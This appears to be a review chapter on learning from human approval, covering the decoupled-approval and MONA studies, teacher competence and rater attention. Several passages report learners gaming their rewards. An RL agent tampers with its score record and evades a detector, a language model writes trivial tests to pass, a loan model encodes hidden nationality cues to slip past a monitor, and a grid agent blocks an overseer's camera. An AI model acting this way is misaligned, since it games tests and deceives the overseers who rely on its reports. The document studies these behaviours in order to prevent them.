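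Suppose a robot can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper with the device that records the scores, which deserves 0. Executing "tamper" makes the device record 10 whatever the teacher answers. In ordinary training the robot executes an action and receives a score for that same action, so "work" earns 1, "tamper" earns 10, and the robot learns to tamper.

With decoupling, let $p$ be the chance that the robot executes "tamper" at a given step. The average recorded scores for the two judged actions are

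$$\text{work: } (1-p)\times 1 + p\times 10 = 1+9p, \qquad \text{tamper: } (1-p)\times 0 + p\times 10 = 10p.$$

"Work" scores higher than tampering by $1-p$. Tampering still inflates the record, but equally often whichever action the teacher is judging. If the robot tampers half the time, the averages are 5.5 for work and 5 for tampering. If it tampers 90% of the time, they are 9.1 and 9, so the robot has little to learn from. If it always tampers, every score is 10 and the robot learns nothing.

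Uesato and colleagues avoid this last problem by assuming that tampering adds to the score instead of replacing it:

$$\text{recorded score} = \text{true score} + c_s$$

The added amount $c_s$ may depend on the situation $s$ that the executed action leads to, but not on which action the teacher is judging. If tampering adds 10, the averages are $1+10p$ and $10p$, so "work" is ahead by 1 however often the robot tampers.

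They prove that, on this assumption, the average change to the policy is the same as if nobody had tampered. In the version of the method called policy gradients, each score multiplies a nudge, $\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)$, that makes the judged action $k$ more probable. Because the executed and judged actions are independent, the average change splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta + c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\,\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k \mid s)\big]$$

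Here $\delta$ is the true approval and $c$ is the amount added by tampering. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so the nudges cancel out on average. The last term is therefore zero, and only the true approval has a lasting effect.

A second version, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of each action's score and favours the action with the highest estimate. While the robot favours tampering, it often both executes "tamper" and asks about it, so the inflated scores still raise the estimate for "tamper". Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making an update smaller when the robot was likely to ask about that action. They tested the example in which tampering adds 10, with 100 runs of each method. The corrected learner favoured the right action at least four-fifths of the time in 98 runs. The uncorrected learner did so in 15 runs, and the learner without decoupling did so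 in none.

The assumption rules out what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandising actions, which raise their own score but not the scores of other actions. For example, the learner might show Hugh a message that persuades him only that showing it was right. Uesato and colleagues concede that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. The method also needs accurate judgements of actions the learner didn't take, which can be hard for a teacher who has to imagine what would have followed.

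The researchers tested decoupling in a simulated 3D world where the learner collected apples. The best plan was to gather the small apples first, then unlock a door and take a large one. The world stored each score as the distance between two blocks, so the learner could change a score by pushing or throwing the blocks. The approval came from a network rather than from people. The researchers had already trained this network on a version of the task with secure scores, and its approval did not take tampering into account.

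| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| One-step approval, policy gradients, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
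| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure scores | 6% | 14.8 |

Tampering fell most with the change to one-step approval. Learners trained this way disturbed blocks they met on the way to an apple but did not seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients it lowered the rate to 6%, the same as for the learner whose scores were secure. That learner gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably close to the rate that accidents alone would produce.

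The detector had caught nearly all the tampering by an earlier learner, but it did badly when a new learner was trained against it. The new learner learned to move the two blocks a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Most results are averages of only two training runs, but the differences between ordinary reinforcement learning and the approval methods are large.

### MONA

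*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google DeepMind, applied Christiano's idea to language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The researchers wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They focused on hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward.

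A MONA learner chooses each action by adding two numbers:

$$a = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big]$$

The first, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Training gives an action no credit for rewards that arrive after later actions, as if the discount factor were 0. All the foresight comes from the overseer, who must not base the approval on what actually happens next.

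Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the first model to write tests that were correct but trivial, for example with the same right answer every time, and then to write code that passed them without solving the problem. The MONA model received less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

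In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher who earned slightly more than she spent, it wrote approvingly of her finances. For an otherwise identical English teacher, it warned that she had "very little disposable income". Its later decision depended on this difference in tone. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its decisions.

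The monitor seems to have had little to do with the hiding. The researchers once accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model with ordinary training still encoded nationality in the tone. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to pass itself a hidden message, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty taught it to.

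The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, where the learner was meant to push only one into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in, but the learner could block the camera with one box and then score with both. Learners that optimised over many steps did this, while MONA learners pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the learner had to plan further ahead to complete the task. They could still find a planning horizon long enough for the task but too short for the learner to discover the benefit of blocking the camera.

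The protection failed when the overseer judged actions by their results. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers based approval on what a fixed decision-making model did with each summary. The model being trained learned to influence that decision through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decision. The model planned only one step ahead, but the approval for that step rewarded the effect of the hidden message.

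Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that the overseer predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the learner does next. Approving only steps that would help the overseer finish the task personally would be safer still, but it would rule out many good plans. At the other extreme, if the overseer waits for the final result and bases approval on it, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

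### What MONA gives up

A MONA learner will miss good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a mistake and later admired it. An overseer who shared their first impression would have given it little approval, so MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

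How much performance MONA loses relative to ordinary training depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer has ideal foresight, MONA finds a policy as good as any that ordinary training could find. If the approval instead reflects how well a particular expert would do from the next situation onwards, the learner does at least as well as that expert, as measured by the reward. Imitation cannot guarantee this much, but the result assumes perfect optimisation with exact values, and no human overseer can supply such values.

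The method also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, a model could look at its tests and write code that lists the expected answers. Such hard-coding is still common among AI agents, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A single flattering answer to a user is also a one-step hack, as is an explanation that makes a bad action look useful to the overseer. Designers can shorten the steps until an overseer can judge each one, but nobody knows how short they would have to be for a very capable system.

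Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems that people would find harder to check. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

The 2025 experiments used overseers that the researchers had designed for each task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the grid with the camera to test an overseer that had to learn what to approve of. It compared the results with the original study's data for neural-network learners. In that data, the learner with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games and did the job as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval, it never cheated and did the job in 99.9%.

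Heath trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to intended behaviour or to cheating, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. The best learner trained this way never cheated either, but it completed the task in only 11.9% of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. A learner that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating is almost no evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath suggests repeating the experiment with about a million steps, which could produce a competent learner or bring the cheating back.

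## Whether the learner must know how competent the teacher is

A robot can learn more from a professional cleaner pressing "good" than from a houseguest doing the same, and almost nothing from someone who praises everything. The views differ on whether the learner must keep track of the teacher's competence. A learner that treats approval as a reward counts every press as +1, whoever gives it. Policy shaping uses a single number, $C$, for the chance that a judgement is right. A learner that treats approval as evidence can estimate the teacher's competence along with the teacher's wishes, separately for each kind of question.

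Suppose a robot starts with even odds that an action is right, and its owner approves of the action three times. If the owner judges correctly 75% of the time and makes each mistake independently, the policy-shaping formula raises the probability that the action is right to 0.96. If the owner is guessing, the probability should stay at 0.5. A robot that wrongly assumes a guessing owner is 75% accurate will therefore be nearly certain that the action is right when the odds are still even. A guessing owner will approve three times in a row one time in eight.

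### When a wrong estimate does harm

A wrong estimate of $C$ doesn't change what the robot does if it learns only from one teacher's comments. Whether the estimate is 0.6 or 0.9, the robot judges the action with the most net approvals most likely to be right. Only an estimate below 0.5 would reverse the ranking.

The value of $C$ matters once the robot has to weigh the comments against other evidence. For example, the policy-shaping robot's own experience favoured turning left, while its owner's comments favoured right. It turned right 63% of the time with $C$ at 0.8, but would do so only 34% of the time with $C$ at 0.55.

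Knowing how competent each teacher is also matters when teachers disagree. Say an expert who is right 95% of the time approves of an action, and two novices who are each right 60% of the time disapprove. A robot that weighted the three opinions by these accuracies would conclude that the action is 89% likely to be right. A robot that assumed 70% accuracy for everyone would put the probability at 30% and side with the novices.

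Griffith and colleagues varied how often a simulated teacher commented and how often its comments were right ($C$). Their learner played small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and knew the true value of $C$. On the scale below, 0 is the reward it earned without a teacher and 1 is the most it could have earned.

| Moves the teacher commented on | Comments that were right | Pac-Man | Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|
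| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | 0.02 |

A teacher who rarely commented but was always right helped more than one who commented constantly but was right barely more often than chance. The unreliable teacher's comments did little damage because the learner knew how unreliable they were. A learner that converted the same comments into rewards scored −0.47 in Pac-Man, much worse than with no teacher.

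The researchers also gave the learner wrong values of $C$, with a teacher who commented on half the moves and was right 80% of the time. When the learner assumed 55%, it learned about as slowly as it did without the comments. When it assumed 100%, it learned faster than with the correct figure. Probably the right comments outnumbered the wrong ones in most situations, and the game's score corrected the learner in the rest. Griffith and colleagues warn that an overestimate can lead to a worse policy, especially when comments are rare.

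Bad advice did more harm in a simulation reported in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019). A robot had to wipe both halves of a table, moving a cup out of the way, and a single wrong move, such as wiping where the cup stood, ended the attempt. Another program sometimes told the robot what to do next, rather than approving what it had just done. When 75% of the advice was right, the robot did no better than without advice, and more frequent advice slightly lowered its reward. At 80% the advice still made little difference, but at 95% it was nearly as good as perfect advice.

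Teachers who were right 80% of the time helped in one study but not in the other. The studies differed in their tasks and also in their learners. Griffith's learner weighed each comment against its own experience, while Cruz's followed either all of the advice or a fixed share of it. When the advice was poor, robots that followed only a quarter of it did better than robots that followed all of it.

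### When a robot should overrule its owner

A robot that knows its owner makes mistakes could sometimes serve its owner better by disobeying. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studied this with orders, which, like approval, are evidence of what a fallible person wants. In each round of its model, a person orders one of several actions, usually but not always the best one. One robot obeys every order, while another infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and takes the action that fits them best.

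They prove that the ideal version of the second robot expects to do at least as well as the obedient one in every round, and that it does better overall unless the person never errs. The robot can infer what someone wants from a long record of orders, even if the latest order is a mistake. If the person is more error-prone, the robot's long-run advantage over the obedient one is larger, but it takes longer to learn because the orders are noisier.

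The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is correct. As with demonstrations, a wrong estimate of how often the person errs only rescales the inferred preferences, so it doesn't harm a robot that picks the preferences that best explain the orders. It can harm the ideal robot, which also starts with beliefs about what people tend to want, because the assumed error rate determines how easily orders can overturn those beliefs.

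Leaving out something the person cares about is much worse than including something irrelevant. An owner might order the robot to use a broom instead of the vacuum cleaner because a baby is asleep. If the robot's model contains only speed and cleanliness, the robot treats the order as a mistake and vacuums. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the relevant features could do worse than one that always obeyed. Irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

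This is a problem for a learner that estimates competence by checking whether the teacher's judgements make sense to it. The owner with the sleeping baby was competent, but the robot was wrong about what mattered.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this fault. A robot with only one order to explain can nearly always find some preferences that make that order the best choice. So the robot obeys for the first ten rounds and checks each order separately to see whether any preferences it can represent would justify it. If too many orders fail the test, the robot's model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this method improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were. The researchers recommend erring on the side of obedience until robots have better models of people.

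### Several teachers with different expertise

Language models learn from many raters, and the usual training methods treat those raters as one person. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, argue that the reliability of a rating depends on both the rater and the question. They mention a project that trained some raters to judge summaries of Reddit posts and others to judge summaries of CNN articles.

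One experiment simulated four teachers, each reliable about a different range of behaviour, and trained learners to balance a pole on a cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. When a random teacher judged each comparison, the average scores were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When the teacher most reliable on that comparison judged it, the averages were 756 and 890. Each average comes from only five runs, and the balancing scores varied widely, but the improvement in walking is too large to dismiss.

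Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's expertise. The researchers tried to avoid these by showing teachers pairs of similar clips. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because comparing two similar clips often gives the learner little information.

The algorithm in these experiments was given each teacher's exact areas of expertise, which it would not have in practice. The results therefore show the gain from knowing expertise exactly, and a learner that has to estimate it will gain less. Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that their first attempts at estimating it were difficult. One idea is to ask a teacher several similar questions and check whether the answers agree. This would expose a teacher who guesses, but not one who is confidently wrong every time.

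A less reliable teacher is sometimes the better one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assume that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The choices of a teacher who never errs show which option is better, but not by how much. Suppose A is worth either 0.5 or 3 more than B. A teacher with a reliability $\beta$ of 1 picks A 62% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so repeated answers would distinguish the two cases. A teacher with a $\beta$ of 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in both.

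In a test with 21 simulated teachers, a learner had to work out how much people valued cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food in a restaurant. A learner that asked whichever teacher it expected to learn most from did better than one that always asked the most reliable teacher. The better learner started with the reliable teachers to find out which features people liked, then moved to the less reliable ones to find out how much people liked each feature.

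This method needs an accurate model of the teachers. Here, the learner knew each teacher's reliability in advance, the teachers all wanted the same things, and their mistakes followed the formula. An encourager, who approves of nearly everything, makes many mistakes, but those mistakes contain no information about how good anything is.

In the later *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues added a penalty for asking. Their learner decides when to ask as well as whom, and it outperformed simpler methods. *Expertise Trees Resolve Knowledge Limitations in Collective Decision-Making* (2023) deals with advisers whose expertise nobody knows beforehand. The system acts on their advice, observes the result of each decision, and divides the possible situations into regions in which different advisers deserve trust. It can do this because it has an independent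 measure of the results, which a robot with only an approval button lacks.

Developers might also estimate expertise from how people write. *ExPerT* (2026) predicts a chatbot user's expertise from the content of their questions and the way they type. Participants were generally more satisfied with answers adapted to this prediction than with unadapted ones, and about as satisfied as with answers adapted to the expertise they reported themselves. The system doesn't use the prediction to weight people's ratings, and greater satisfaction doesn't show that the prediction is accurate enough for that.

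### How children weigh praise

Children face the same problem with adults who praise everything. In *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise* (Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues, 2018), 40 four- and five-year-olds traced two shapes, then put the tracings away in envelopes. They watched videos of two teachers judging another child's three good tracings and three bad ones. One teacher called all six great, while the other called the good ones great and the bad ones okay. An experimenter then told each child that each teacher had looked at one of the child's own tracings and called it great, and asked which tracing was best.

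The children chose the tracing praised by the selective teacher 72.5% of the time. Adults judging someone else's hidden tracings did so 87.2% of the time. The children might simply have valued rare praise, so the researchers replaced the generous teacher with one who praised only the three bad tracings. Of 23 four-year-olds, 17 still chose the tracing praised by the teacher whose praise had matched the quality of the work.

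These children needed only six examples to see that one teacher's praise was more informative. They saw this because they could judge the other child's tracings themselves, just as a robot can work out how to interpret its owner's button presses from a task it already knows.

Young children also respond to kindness. In *The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2025) showed preschoolers videos of two teachers. One gave another child praise and presents, while the other only remarked that the child had finished. When the teachers later gave different names for unfamiliar objects, the preschoolers tended to trust the generous one, especially the youngest. Nothing in the videos showed which teacher knew more about objects, so the children had little besides generosity to judge by.

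When children know who has been accurate, they usually use that knowledge. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment, in which two people name familiar objects, one correctly and one incorrectly, and preschoolers then prefer to learn new names from the accurate one. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds and found medium-to-large preferences for the more knowledgeable person. Children of four to six still favoured the knowledgeable person when that person was unpleasant and the ignorant one was nice, but three-year-olds didn't.

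Even three-year-olds can choose whom to ask based on what each person is good at. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe experiments in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at mending them. The children went to the first for a name and to the second for a repair.

Children find it harder to compare two people who both make mistakes. In the four studies in *Are children’s judgments of another’s accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?*, four-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate person 51% of the time, no better than chance. The figure was 59% at five, 68% at six and 80% at seven. Even the seven-year-olds accepted the more accurate person's answers only 59% of the time.

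These results are averages over groups, and individual children are less consistent. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?* cites studies in which the same child's choices changed with the order of the questions, or because the child wanted to be silly. Trust also depends on the kind of teacher. In *Living in a digital ecology*, three- and four-year-olds stopped trusting robots and voice assistants that had been wrong, but kept trusting people who had been.

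### How fine the model has to be

A single figure for competence was enough for the 26 people who taught a learner to play Pac-Man in the study by Cederborg and colleagues. Most people can tell a good move from a bad one in that game, and the learner can eventually use the score to correct its mistakes. Many household routines are similar, since an owner who can judge one wiped table can judge the next.

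A single figure for the teacher's competence misleads the learner when competence varies with the question, even if the figure is correct on average. Suppose an owner is right 95% of the time about whether a room is tidy, but only 55% of the time about whether a pan can go in the dishwasher. If both questions come up equally often, the average is 75%, and a robot using that average will be 96% confident after three approvals on either question. It should be more than 99.9% confident about the room and only 65% confident about the pan. As a result, it will ruin some pans and be more cautious than necessary when tidying.

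The same difficulty affects a learner that chooses each action according to how much people would approve of it on reflection. The learner has to learn this from real ratings, which predict that approval better on some questions than on others.

A finer model needs more data, though. If a developer checks 20 of a rater's judgements on one kind of question and finds 15 correct, the estimate of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Doing this for 50 raters on ten kinds of question would take 10,000 judgements with known answers. Using poor estimates for every rater and kind of question could easily be worse than using a good estimate of the overall average.

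An experiment could settle whether the extra detail is worthwhile. Researchers would recruit real people with different expertise to judge work of known quality, then train three learners on the same judgements. The first would use one reliability figure for everyone, the second a figure for each person, and the third a figure for each person and kind of question. The second and third would have to estimate their figures from the data, and the comparison would count any checked answers they used against them. The tasks should include some mistakes that most raters share, because disagreement between raters can't reveal those. If the third learner did better on new work only when it had thousands of checked answers, the coarser model would be the sensible choice for a household robot, but the finer one might still be worthwhile for a company that trains a language model on millions of ratings.

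## Whether the learner must know how closely the teacher looked

An owner who can easily tell a clean floor from a dirty one may still misjudge a floor after glancing at it from the doorway. Competence is how well a teacher can judge when looking properly, and attention is how much of the relevant evidence the teacher takes in. A learner that has information only about its owner's competence will give the owner's judgement the same weight after a glance as after an inspection.

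Suppose a hundred people compare two rooms that robots have cleaned, and the votes split 50 to 50. The rooms may be equally clean, or one robot may have swept the dust under the rug and hardly anyone lifted it. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A standard reward model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, gives the two rooms the same score in both cases, so the hidden dust does not lower the room's score.

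Xing expects hidden differences to matter most in the comparisons that developers most need to get right. An answer can be fluent but subtly misleading, and a plan can look helpful but cause trouble later. Raters have limited time, so they tend to check what they can judge quickly, such as length, format and confidence.

### Attention as a multiplier

Xing's model draws on rational inattention, a theory from economics in which people look into a choice only as far as seems worth the effort. It describes each vote between two options by

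$$\text{log odds} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

The log odds express the share of votes on a different scale, where an even split is 0, a 73% majority is 1, and an 88% majority is 2. The true difference in value, $\Delta$, is what the rater would see after considering everything relevant. Attention, $\beta$, multiplies that difference and is never negative. The default, $\eta$, is a pull towards one option regardless of its merits, perhaps because it appears first or has a familiar format.

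The Bradley–Terry formula is the special case with no default and the same attention for every comparison. In Xing's model, the cleaner of two rooms gets 55% of the votes if the rooms differ by 0.2 and attention is 1, or if they differ by 4 and attention is 0.05.

The economic theory supports this formula only loosely, because Xing derives it for a person facing one particular state of the evidence and then assumes that votes in general follow the same form.

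### When no single score fits the votes

A reward model gives each option one score, so if it predicts log odds of 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, it must predict 3 for A over C. Xing proves that one set of scores can fit the votes exactly only if the log odds in the votes add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and back to A.

Votes pass this test if raters give every pair the same attention and there is no default, and the fitted scores are then the true values multiplied by a constant. Uneven attention usually makes the votes fail. But votes can pass even when the scores are wrong. If raters consistently favour concise answers, one set of scores may fit the votes perfectly, and the reward will then include the raters' preference for conciseness.

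Developers can fit a reward model whether or not the votes pass the test. Xing shows that when the votes are fairly even, the fitted scores approach those whose differences best match the log odds by least squares, with more weight on the pairs that raters judged more often. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developers chose.

Xing gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. Options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and raters judge each pair equally often. Attention, log odds and fitted scores are all measured in multiples of a small unit.

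| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.67 |
| B over C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.33 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.67 |

All three majorities favour the better option. But the log odds around the loop add up to 1 + 5 − 1 = 5 instead of 0, so no scores can fit all three. With three options and equal weights, the best score for each option is the sum of its log odds against the other two, divided by three. A gets (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, B gets (−1 + 5)/3 = 1.33, and C gets (−1 − 5)/3 = −2, which puts B above A. Xing sets C's score to 0 and reports 8/3 for A and 10/3 for B, which are the same scores moved up by 2.

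The reversal is easier to see in votes. If the small unit is 0.4, then 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 votes in total, B wins 128 and C wins 52. When raters judge every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their total wins, so it puts B first. B loses narrowly to A but beats C by a wide margin, and that margin is wide only because people could see the difference between B and C.

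Attention could plausibly vary like this if, for example, B and C are nearly identical answers to a medical question, except that C gives the wrong dose. People comparing B and C side by side would easily see the difference, but if A has a different layout, people comparing it with C may never notice the dose. More votes would only make the developers more confident in the wrong ranking.

### What votes alone cannot separate

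A different formula would not solve the general problem, because the same vote can fit different true differences. A 73% vote for A has log odds of about 1. This could come from a true difference of 1 with attention of 1, or a true difference of 10 with attention of 0.1. It could also come from a true difference of −1, meaning B is better, with attention of 1 and a default of 2 in A's favour, perhaps because A is longer.

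Xing proves that the same is true of a whole set of votes. For any values of the options and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. Using a larger reward model or collecting more votes of the same kind can't show which explanation is correct.

If developers could rule out defaults, any majority would favour the better option, so in the three-option example they could find the right order by counting majorities. They still wouldn't know how much better A is than B, which a learner needs to know when it has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely disaster.

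Low attention also makes each vote less informative. If developers know the default and the attention, the information in one vote about the true difference is

$$\beta^2 q(1-q) \le \frac{\beta^2}{4}$$

where $q$ is the probability of a vote for the first option. Halving attention therefore cuts the information per vote to about a quarter when votes are nearly even. Suppose the true difference is 0.5, there is no default, and developers want the majority to be right 95% of the time. With attention of 1 they need about 40 votes. With attention of 0.5 they need about 170, and with 0.1 about 4,300. Halving attention halves the majority's lead, and because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, it takes four times as many votes to detect the smaller lead. With attention of 0, no number of votes is enough.

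This is a problem for learners that choose their own questions. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a comparison is most informative when the votes are likely to be evenly split, so a learner may keep asking about such pairs. If the votes are split because nobody can see the difference, the answers will be random and the learner will learn little from them.

### Chatbot votes and tilted bars

Xing applied the cycle test to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one. The data contained 57,477 contests among 64 models. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

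Chance alone makes some loops fail to add up, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. In the real data, 4.2% of the variation in the log odds did not fit any single set of scores, compared with an average of 2.5% in the simulations. Chance would produce a share that large less than 1% of the time (p = 0.008).

The misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, where 1 bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, and part of that loss is sampling noise. The result also weakens to p = 0.06 when ties count as half a win for each side. The study is evidence against a single score for chatbots, but it is weak evidence about attention, because uneven attention is only one possible cause of the loops. The votes combine many people and questions, and groups with different tastes can produce such loops even if everyone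 reads carefully.

In the other data set, the true differences were known. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle, while the experimenters recorded their response times and where they looked. One step of difference between the bars changed the log odds by 0.45 for one person and 2.70 for another, a sixfold range. Some of that range could come from differences in eyesight or effort, since the model's $\beta$ includes all such factors.

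A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real difference. Looking longer at a bar may have led people to choose it, or they may have looked longer because they were already leaning towards it.

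### Robots that know whether anyone is watching

Robot researchers had already used the teacher's attention more simply. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018) imagine a robot that has learned to put cups away and is still looking for a faster method. If it experiments while nobody is there to stop it, it could leave broken glass all over the kitchen.

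The algorithm, attention-modified policy shaping (AMPS), builds on policy shaping, which treats approval as a label on an action. While someone is watching, the robot divides its choices between actions the teacher has never seen and actions the teacher has approved of. While nobody is watching, it takes only approved actions, if it has any.

In a simulation of a robot pushing a cup across a table, AMPS collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping when the teacher watched 20 of 100 attempts, but only 6% more when the teacher watched all of them. A trial with ten people showed no statistically significant difference.

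Teachers also need to know when to look up from what they are doing. *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping* (Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2019) adds requests for attention. The robot asks only when no action in its current situation has earned more approval than disapproval, and it waits a while between requests. In simulation it collected 11% more reward than a robot that asked at regular intervals, and it needed attention for 19 actions instead of 185.

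The researchers then had 12 people teach a real robot to sort cups while also copying out lists of words. People copied 136 words on average when the robot chose when to call them over, compared with 77 when they chose for themselves. When the robot chose, it received feedback on 3 of its 12 actions instead of about 6, and did no worse when the researchers continued its training in simulation. Twelve actions is very little training, so a difference could easily have gone unnoticed. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* also does not assume that the teacher is always watching, and has teacher and student decide together when the teacher gives advice.

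Knowing whether the teacher is present also helps a learner interpret silence. A learner that treats silence as feedback will draw false conclusions when the teacher is away. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that earlier methods did not distinguish an absent teacher from one who watched and said nothing.

These robots had a crude measure of attention. In the 2018 simulations and trial, the researchers set the periods of attention in advance. In 2019 the participants wore a red jacket, and the robot counted them as attentive if its camera saw red in front of the table. It also assumed that each comment had a 90% chance of being right. The robot would have counted an owner in a red jacket as fully attentive even if the owner never looked under the rug.

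REPaIR, a later framework by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, comes closer to Xing's problem. It assumes that the quality of feedback can depend on the situation and the action, as when a vision system loses sight of objects beyond a certain range. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) still treats inattentive and inaccurate teachers as separate problems, with different algorithms. The two problems overlap when dust is hidden, because the owner's inattention to the rug makes their judgement of the floor inaccurate.

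### Recording time and gaze

Xing argues that response time supplies what votes lack, and that annotation platforms could easily release it. The usual theory of response times, the drift-diffusion model, explains why this might work. A person gathers noisy evidence that drifts towards the better option at a speed $v$, and decides when the total reaches a threshold $b$, which measures how cautious they are. The probability of choosing the better option and the average time taken are

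$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The votes depend only on the product of $b$ and $v$, but the time also depends on their ratio. The table compares three raters, with time in arbitrary units.

| Comparison | Threshold $b$ | Drift $v$ | Votes for the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal options, careful rater | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
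| Very different options, hasty rater | 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Very different options, careful rater who can see only a fifth of the difference | 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |

The learner can identify the hasty rater from response time, because that rater decides 25 times as fast as the others. But response time doesn't distinguish a careful rater who faces a hidden difference from one who faces a close call, because the evidence builds up equally slowly for both. A rater who studied both rooms for a minute without lifting the rug will look like someone comparing two equally clean rooms. The tilted bars don't contradict this, since both bars were in plain view.

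The method also needs to know how cautious raters are. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference even if each person makes only one choice, provided that everyone has the same threshold for caution. In a test on 98 people who chose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the method's estimate scored 0.998, where 1 means perfect agreement with a benchmark built from each person's own choices. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at about 0.993 to 0.994.

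If thresholds differ between people, the threshold estimate in Echenique and colleagues' method settles on that of the least cautious person. They suggest estimating a separate threshold for each known group, such as people doing the same kind of task. That won't help with a rater who reads carefully in the morning and rushes in the afternoon, unless the groups also account for time of day. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times let a reward model adapt to new raters when votes alone could not, but it too uses the same threshold for everyone.

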